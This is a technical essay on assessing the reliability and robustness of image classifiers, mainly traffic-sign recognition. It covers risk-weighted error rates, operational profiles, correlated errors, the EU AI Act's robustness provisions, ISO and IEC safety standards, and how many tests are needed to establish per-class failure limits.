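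That calculation may understate the danger of attacks, because the attacks tested were designed to cause any error, not specifically a harmful one. Only about 4% of EfficientNetB0's errors under attack on GTSRB were at level 2, and an attacker who aimed for those errors could probably cause more of them. The attacks also seem weak, since undefended networks still classified about half of the GTSRB signs correctly, whereas Xu and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network classified no images correctly at a similar perturbation size. The voting system's lead is also uncertain, because Gao and colleagues do not describe an attack aimed at the combined vote.

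### Operational profiles

An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system encounters in use. The class and condition exposures in the risk sum form a simple operational profile. The idea comes from software engineering, and Zhao (2026) gives a current account of it in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. A program's failure rate depends on both the program and how it is used, so two people can see the same program fail at different rates if one more often enters the inputs that trigger a fault.

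Zhao separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often failures will occur. Software can have many faults that rarely cause failures. In Adams's study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults that users observed were of a kind that caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's example, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. An adversarial attack looks for faults, so its success rate measures the share of inputs that have a harmful perturbation nearby, not how often a driver will meet one.

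The two purposes can share one test if the tester corrects for how the test inputs were chosen. In the fog example, each percentage point of error adds 0.05 to the expected harm for stop signs but only 0.005 for information signs, so the stop signs need the most precise measurement. A random sample of 1,000 foggy signs would include about 50 stop signs, and the standard error of A's expected harm would be about 0.22. If the tester instead uses 610 stop signs, 360 speed limit signs and 30 information signs, and weights the results by each class's real share, the standard error falls to about 0.08.

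*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies operational profiles to robustness tests. The method divides the space of possible inputs into small cells, measures the classifier's error rate in each and weights it by how often inputs fall there:

probability of misclassification = Σ_i (frequency of cell i) × (error rate in cell i)

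Each cell has to be small enough for all its inputs to belong to one true class. Suppose four cells have frequencies of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1% and error rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 30%. The overall error rate is 0.65%, and the rarest cell contributes almost half of it.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues warn that balanced datasets, which have equally many examples of each class, misrepresent how often the classes occur in use. In the fog example, a balanced test would give average errors of 5.3% for A and 4.0% for B, the reverse of their order on the road. B, the less harmful classifier, would score better, but only because stop signs are both rare and important in this example. The sum also treats all errors alike, although a red traffic light read as green matters far more for safety than most other mistakes. Weighting each cell by severity would turn the sum into an estimate of risk.

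Siedel and colleagues object that this approach does not scale well to inputs with many values. If a tester divides each value into ten intervals, an input with two values has 100 cells, but a small colour photograph with 3,072 values has 10 to the power of 3,072. Using classes and named conditions as cells avoids this problem, since 43 signs under ten conditions make only 430 combinations.

A drawback is that each combination mixes easy and hard inputs. Suppose a classifier misreads 1% of stop signs in thin fog and 20% in dense fog. A test with equal amounts of each gives an error rate of 10.5%, but on a road where 90% of foggy days have thin fog, the rate is 2.9%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which estimates the reliability of systems built from several language models, therefore requires the inputs within a group to be interchangeable in difficulty.

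Exposures are also estimates. If a log of 200 signs contains ten stop signs, the 95% Wilson interval for their true share is about 2.7% to 9.0%, so their contribution to A's harm in fog could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.90. A small log may also contain no examples of a rare class, in which case its estimated risk would be zero. *More Agents, More Reliable?* handles small logs by using a range of prior beliefs about the shares instead of a single one. If the prior beliefs together carry the weight of two observations, the expected share of a sign that never appears among 200 lies between 0 and 2 ÷ 202, or about 1%. At A's 10% error rate and a severity of 100, a 1% share would add 0.1 to the expected harm.

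Operational logs may lack the detail needed to assign severities to errors. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied logs that record failures without distinguishing false positives from false negatives. They show that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. A record that a fleet made four sign errors is therefore a poor substitute for a record of which signs the cars misread and what they mistook them for.

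### Errors that persist from frame to frame

The earlier comparison of hidden and false signs treated errors at different moments as independent. On that assumption, if A had a 10% chance of misreading each video frame of a foggy stop sign, its chance of misreading ten frames in a row would be one in ten billion. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because dirt on the sign or fog in front of it is still there in the next frame. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) similarly notes that a system that overestimates the distance to an object in one frame is more likely to overestimate it in the next.

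Suppose A misreads 8% of foggy stop signs in every frame and the rest in 2.2% of frames. Its error rate per frame is still 10%, but the chance that it misreads all ten frames is now 8%. If one misread frame is enough to cause harm, correlation lowers the risk instead. The chance of at least one error in ten frames falls from 65% with independent errors to 26%. The tester therefore needs to know what pattern of errors causes harm before using a per-frame error rate in the risk sum.

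*The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, proposes writing this connection down. The assessor first defines the harmful sequence, such as repeated errors in locating an oncoming car, which can lead to a wrong estimate of its speed and a dangerous left turn. A "linking expression" then gives an upper bound on the probability of that sequence, based on the probabilities of single-frame errors. This expression can differ between conditions, because fog and darkness may produce different patterns of error. For signs, it is simpler to test on whole approaches to a sign and count each approach once.

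Correlation between cars' errors also matters. A sticker on a stop sign can fool every car that uses the same classifier, so one attack may cause many errors at the same place. The expected harm is the same as for that many separate errors, but it occurs all at once.

### Parts of the system that catch or worsen errors

A wrong answer does harm only if the rest of the system acts on it. The analysis by Gao and colleagues omits the chance of detecting a failure in time, which failure mode and effects analysis normally includes. A tester can account for detection by multiplying each severity by the share of errors that the rest of the system doesn't catch.

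Accounting for the errors a map catches can reverse a choice between classifiers. If a map catches 95% of missed stop signs but no other errors, expected harm in the fog example is 0.22 for A and 0.26 for B, so A becomes the better choice. If the map instead catches 90% of misread speed limits but no missed stop signs, expected harm is 0.53 for A and 0.15 for B, and B's lead grows. The catch rate also has to be specific to the condition and the class, since a map may include every permanent stop sign but none of the temporary ones at roadworks.

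*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates this filtering for motorway driving. The model multiplies the probability of each speed range by the probability of a potentially dangerous traffic situation at that speed:

0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 ≈ 0.20

About one severe perception error in five can then become a failure of the whole vehicle, so the perception system may make up to five severe errors for every vehicle failure the target allows. This assumes that the car misses objects equally often at every speed. The paper acknowledges that this may not hold, partly because a faster car needs to see objects that are further away.

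Parts of the system other than the classifier can also be the main source of risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) simulated accidents at junctions and found that the failure rate of the driving policy, the software that decides how the car moves, mattered far more than that of perception. The simulations assumed that perception fails between once in 10,000 and once in a million cases. Suppose the driving policy fails on one in 1,000 hazards that the car detects and on half of those it misses. If perception fails once in 10,000 cases, its failures account for about 5% of the accidents. If it fails in 10% of cases, as A does with stop signs in fog, they account for 98%. The simulation result therefore may not hold for a class and a condition in which the classifier is weak.

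Catch rates are hard to measure from driving records. Salako and Muhammad describe a common design in which a checker approves or rejects the main system's proposals and a fallback takes over when necessary. If the checker makes the car brake and nothing happens, the record does not show whether braking was necessary. An analyst must reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, and the answer depends on the model used.

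A second classifier can check the first only to the extent that it fails on different inputs. If two classifiers each have an error rate p and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both are wrong is p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p at 2%, that is 0.04% for independent errors and 0.63% for a correlation of 0.3, about sixteen times as high. Fog is likely to raise the correlation because it hides the same details from both. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) examined whether redundant systems would make it practical to prove that automated driving is safer than human driving. Redundancy helps as much as it would with independent errors only if the correlation is about as small as the error rate. Even with nearly uncorrelated errors, the test would need at least 36.9 billion frames for two systems and 5.04 billion for three. For stop signs in fog, a tester should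 therefore run both classifiers on the same pictures and count how often they fail together, instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

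## Risk levels and robustness thresholds in law and safety standards

A risk estimate can show that one traffic-sign classifier does less harm than another, but deciding whether either is safe enough to use requires a limit on acceptable risk. European law and engineering standards both sort risks into levels and set stricter requirements for higher levels. The law assigns one category to a whole AI system, while engineers assign a level to each safety function, such as stopping at a junction. Neither the law nor the standards set a minimum robustness score for individual classes.

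### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU adopted its Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024. As Tamponi and colleagues explain, it divides systems into four categories: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Most duties concern high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in certain regulated products and AI for listed uses in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. A provider must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it in Europe. The category applies to the whole system, so a program that checks skin lesions has the same category for melanomas as for moles.

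*Article 15* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (European Commission website) requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It names no robustness metric, perturbation size or percentage, and doesn't mention classes. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in their surroundings, which would cover fog. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and notes that earlier work had paid them little attention.

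Two other articles of the EU AI Act come closer to requiring class-level scores. *Article 9* requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and suit the system's purpose. The provider of a lesion classifier could set a minimum recall for malignant lesions, but it could instead set a single average for all lesions.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires that users be told what levels of accuracy and robustness they can expect, and any known circumstances that may affect those levels. A provider who knows that fog sharply lowers recall for one class would arguably have to disclose it. The article also requires, "when appropriate", information about the system's performance for specific people or groups on whom it will be used. This could mean separate results for patients with darker skin. It might also cover patients with melanoma,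 a group that corresponds to one of the classifier's classes, but the article doesn't settle that. The group requirement doesn't extend to classes of objects, such as stop signs.

### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. It attributes the delay to technical standards that were not ready and countries that had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

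The 2028 date would apply to a skin lesion classifier sold as a medical device if the device needs an outside assessment. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify the cases in which it will relax individual requirements, possibly including Article 15, because a product law already gives equal protection.

Most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to cars and certain other products. Lawmakers are to add matching requirements to the laws for those products "in due course". The 2026 regulation added machinery to this group, with matching rules due by 2 August 2028.

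Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new units of the same model. A company that sells its first lesion scanner in July 2028 could therefore keep selling that model unchanged without having to meet Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

### Where the technical standards stand

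The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers don't have to follow these standards, but authorities presume that a system built to them complies with the law. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, accepted the request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. Tamponi and colleagues reported a new target of early 2026.

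The robustness standard is much further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for Part 5, "Robustness", and lists no draft. Accuracy became a separate Part 4 on DIN's list the same day. The two subjects previously shared Part 2 in DIN's records, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists Part 2 as a standard on transparency.

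Two related drafts are further along. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to members for comment in May 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists a June 2026 draft on cybersecurity that covers adversarial examples. This draft comes from a different working group than the robustness standard, so a provider who wants a minimum recall for one class, both in fog and under attack, may have to consult two standards.

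The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. The first part, ISO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), gives an overview of methods. The second, ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods, including the proofs behind certified scores. The third covers statistical tests. By mid-2026, ISO's members had finished voting on the draft of the third part, but ISO still listed it as under development.

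The December 2025 draft of Part 3, by ISO (2025), comes closest to requiring class-level scores. An organisation that follows it must:

- set a threshold before the test, to suit the task and the use, and justify it in writing
- test each kind of perturbation separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations
- compare each part of the system's domain (the range of inputs it is meant for) with the threshold for that part
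- repeat the test after deployment on data from actual use

The draft gives no threshold values. A developer could treat stop signs in fog as one part of the domain with its own minimum, or divide the domain by weather alone and average over all signs.

One type of threshold in the draft limits the drop in performance between normal and difficult conditions, which would also work badly for single classes. In the earlier fog example, recall fell from 95% to 76% for lorries and from 60% to 45% for bicycles. If the limit were 16 points, bicycles would pass and lorries would fail, although the classifier recognises a much larger share of lorries in fog. A class therefore needs a minimum recall under the difficult condition as well as a limit on the drop.

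The draft recommends using estimated distances to misclassification, such as CLEVER's, only to compare networks, not to judge whether one network is robust enough.

### Why general standards leave thresholds open

Tamponi and colleagues attribute the lack of thresholds to the attempt to write one standard for all AI systems. A threshold is meaningful only if we know which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which perturbations the system will meet. Both depend on the application. A video filter for children needs high precision in what it lets through, because showing a harmful video is worse than blocking a few harmless ones. A system that looks for shoplifters may need high recall instead.

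Two medical classifiers illustrate the problem. Both use convolutional networks to find disease in images, but researchers tested them in different ways. They tested the kidney cancer classifier with six adversarial attacks, each at three strengths. They trained the tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in China and tested it on X-rays from the United States. A threshold for one test would be of no use in the other, because the first measures performance under attack and the second measures how much performance drops between countries.

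The European institutions have also given mixed instructions. In a report, the Commission's Joint Research Centre asks for a small number of general requirements that are still clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible. The Commission is more flexible in its formal request, where it allows specifications for particular sectors and expects standards to offer at least a range of technical options.

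They propose layers of standards. A general layer would define terms and principles, and standards for each sector would list the perturbations that matter there and link them to suitable tests and thresholds. The standards bodies would also maintain a shared repository of current methods and experience so that the advice doesn't go out of date between revisions.

In November 2025 they doubted that Part 3 of ISO/IEC 24029 could supply enough detail for different contexts. The draft that appeared the next month supports this doubt, because it explains when to set a threshold and what to base it on, but not how high it should be. Their own proposal doesn't give any values either, but class-level minimums would fit naturally in it, since a standard for traffic-sign recognition could name the individual signs.

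### Levels for a safety function

Engineers have long used levels with numerical limits. A safety integrity level (SIL) is the reliability required of a part, based on an analysis of the risk if it fails. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) gives the limits set by the International Electrotechnical Commission, with one set for parts that operate only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for parts in continuous use.

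| Level | Occasional use: failures per use | Continuous use: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The automotive counterpart is the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers grade each hazardous event by its severity, by exposure to the situation, and by how easily a driver could control it. These grades determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest, while less serious events need only ordinary quality management. An event gets D only if it has the worst grade on all three scales, and each step down on any scale lowers the level by one.

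Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) come closer to class-level scoring than the Act's categories do. "The car drives through a stop sign" and "the car brakes for a false stop sign on a motorway" are separate events and can get different levels, just as recall and precision are separate scores. But an ASIL mainly governs how carefully engineers must develop and check a system, along with limits on random hardware faults. It doesn't convert into a recall for the "stop" class. A misread sign also differs from a burnt-out component, since the classifier may be working exactly as its developers built it.

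ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses this kind of failure. It applies to AI in safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs. It describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that no "unreasonable risk" remains. It does not cover the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks, and sets no threshold for individual classes.

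### About 30,000 tests for one class

Suppose a carmaker nevertheless decides that its classifier may misread at most one stop sign in 10,000, the SIL 4 limit for occasional use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than p, this chance has to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

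Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below the SIL 4 limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 tests without a failure. The SIL 3 limit takes 2,995, SIL 2 takes 299 and SIL 1 takes 29. If one test fails, the SIL 4 limit takes about 47,400 tests.

A classifier that meets the requirement can also fail this test by chance. If its true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the maximum allowed, it has only a 37% chance of passing all 29,956 tests. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

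The usual test sets are far too small. The last column below gives the lowest failure rate a tester could establish for a class, at 95% confidence, if the classifier classified every image correctly.

| Test set | Images in the class | Lowest failure rate that a perfect result can show |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50 | 5.8% |
| GTSRB, smallest class | 60 | 4.9% |
| GTSRB, largest class | 750 | 0.40% |
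| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.30% |

A perfect result would therefore support SIL 1 for an ImageNet class and SIL 2 for a CIFAR-10 class. GTSRB has 12,630 test images in total, fewer than half the number needed for one sign at SIL 4. Testing all 43 signs separately would take about 1.3 million images, and 95% confidence that every sign meets the limit at once would take about 2.9 million.

A limit per use also doesn't suit a sign classifier, which works continuously. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit for road vehicles of one failure per 100 million driving hours. If a car passes four stop signs an hour and every misreading leads to a failure, the classifier may misread only one sign in 400 million, and showing that would take about 1.2 billion tests. If other parts of the car catch 99.9% of the errors, the number of tests falls to about 1.2 million, but the carmaker must then also show that they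 catch that many.

### Whether the tests represent real use

The calculation assumes that the test images are a random sample of the images the classifier will process in use. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image datasets are almost never random samples. Dataset makers usually choose a list of classes, decide how many images each should have, and fill these quotas from search engines or convenient photographs. Survey researchers call this quota sampling. It has a poor record compared with random sampling and gives reliable estimates only under strict assumptions, including that selection within each quota is close to random. Goldman and Tsotsos also cite an experiment in which researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 using the original procedures, and classifiers did much worse on them than on the originals.

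This objection applies to class-level scores, because dividing a dataset by class doesn't make the images within each class more representative. Suppose one stop sign in 1,000 is partly covered by snow and the classifier misreads half of these signs, but the test set contains none of them. The classifier's failure rate on the road is then at least 1 in 2,000, five times the limit, even if it passed all 30,000 tests. Testing it on more images from the same source would not reveal the problem.

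Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that test sets have little statistical foundation and that evaluators should instead examine how a model reaches its decisions. That seems too strong for applications where a random sample is possible. They describe one such application, in which a hospital collects every X-ray it takes in a year. Test results from those X-rays hold for that hospital as long as its X-rays don't change much from year to year.

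A carmaker could similarly record all signs on randomly chosen journeys by its own fleet. If 5% of signs are stop signs, it would have to record about 600,000 signs to find 30,000 of them. If one stop sign in 50 appears in fog, it would have to record 30 million signs to find 30,000 stop signs in fog, and someone would have to check the true class of each. It would need even more than this, because repeated passes of the same sign are not independent tests.

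### An illustrative minimum for each class

Since no law or standard supplies class-level minimums, the following table shows one way to construct them. It is an illustration, and its numbers have no official standing. It grades the harm of misreading a class as 1, 10 or 100 units and allows each class to cause 0.001 units of expected harm per hour of driving:

minimum recall = 1 − 0.001 ÷ (severity × encounters per hour)

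| Severity of a misreading | Met once in 100 hours | Met once in 10 hours | Met once an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (delay or inconvenience) | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 (minor injury) | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 100 (serious injury or death) | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |

The formula solves the risk sum for the error rate of one class. Unlike a single minimum for every class, it sets the highest minimums for classes that are both common and dangerous. A stop sign encountered once an hour would need a recall of 99.999%, and establishing that takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. The allowance of 0.001 units is a judgement, and making it ten times stricter raises every minimum by one step on the scale.

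Besides merging classes to inflate scores, a developer can easily exploit the table by splitting them to lower the required minimum. If a developer divides "stop" into ten classes by the sign's design, each met once in ten hours, the minimum for each falls from 99.999% to 99.99%. The harm allowed from stop signs as a whole then rises tenfold, although neither the signs nor the classifier has changed. A regulator could prevent this by setting one limit on harm for the whole system and dividing it among the classes.

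A more basic difficulty is deciding which recall the minimum applies to. If it applies to robust recall under attack, the result depends on ε. For example, the MNIST network mnist-net would pass a 90% minimum at an ε of 0.012 and fail it at 0.04, and the network's use does not determine which ε is right. An l∞ limit of 8/255 does not correspond to a density of fog or a size of sticker, and someone who puts a sticker on a real sign has no reason to stay within it.

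Fixing ε by regulation would make results comparable. But at the usual value of 8/255, the leading classifier on RobustBench averages 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so at least one of its classes must fall below even the lowest minimum in the table. A rule that applied these minimums at 8/255 would reject every classifier on that leaderboard without showing that any of them is dangerous in use.

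A classifier can have both a low robust recall and a low failure rate, because robust recall measures performance on attacked inputs, while the failure rate covers all inputs. Suppose a classifier misreads 0.005% of unaltered stop signs and 30% of attacked ones, and attackers alter one sign in 100,000. Its robust recall is only 70%, but its overall failure rate is about 0.0053%, so it meets a requirement to read at least 99.99% of stop signs correctly. Another classifier might have a robust recall of 99% but misread 20% of stop signs in fog. If 5% of stop signs appear in fog, those errors alone give a failure rate of 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% limit.

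The table also allows a lower requirement for rare classes because of their low exposure. This makes sense for weather but not for attackers, who can choose a rare sign as easily as a common one.

The minimums are easier to defend if they apply to failures under conditions observable on the road, such as real stop signs photographed when visibility is below 100 metres. Exposure can then be estimated from weather records, and the failure rate from a random sample of journeys. Attacks need a separate requirement based on severity and on what an attacker could physically do to the sign. ε should be used only to compare classifiers in the same test.
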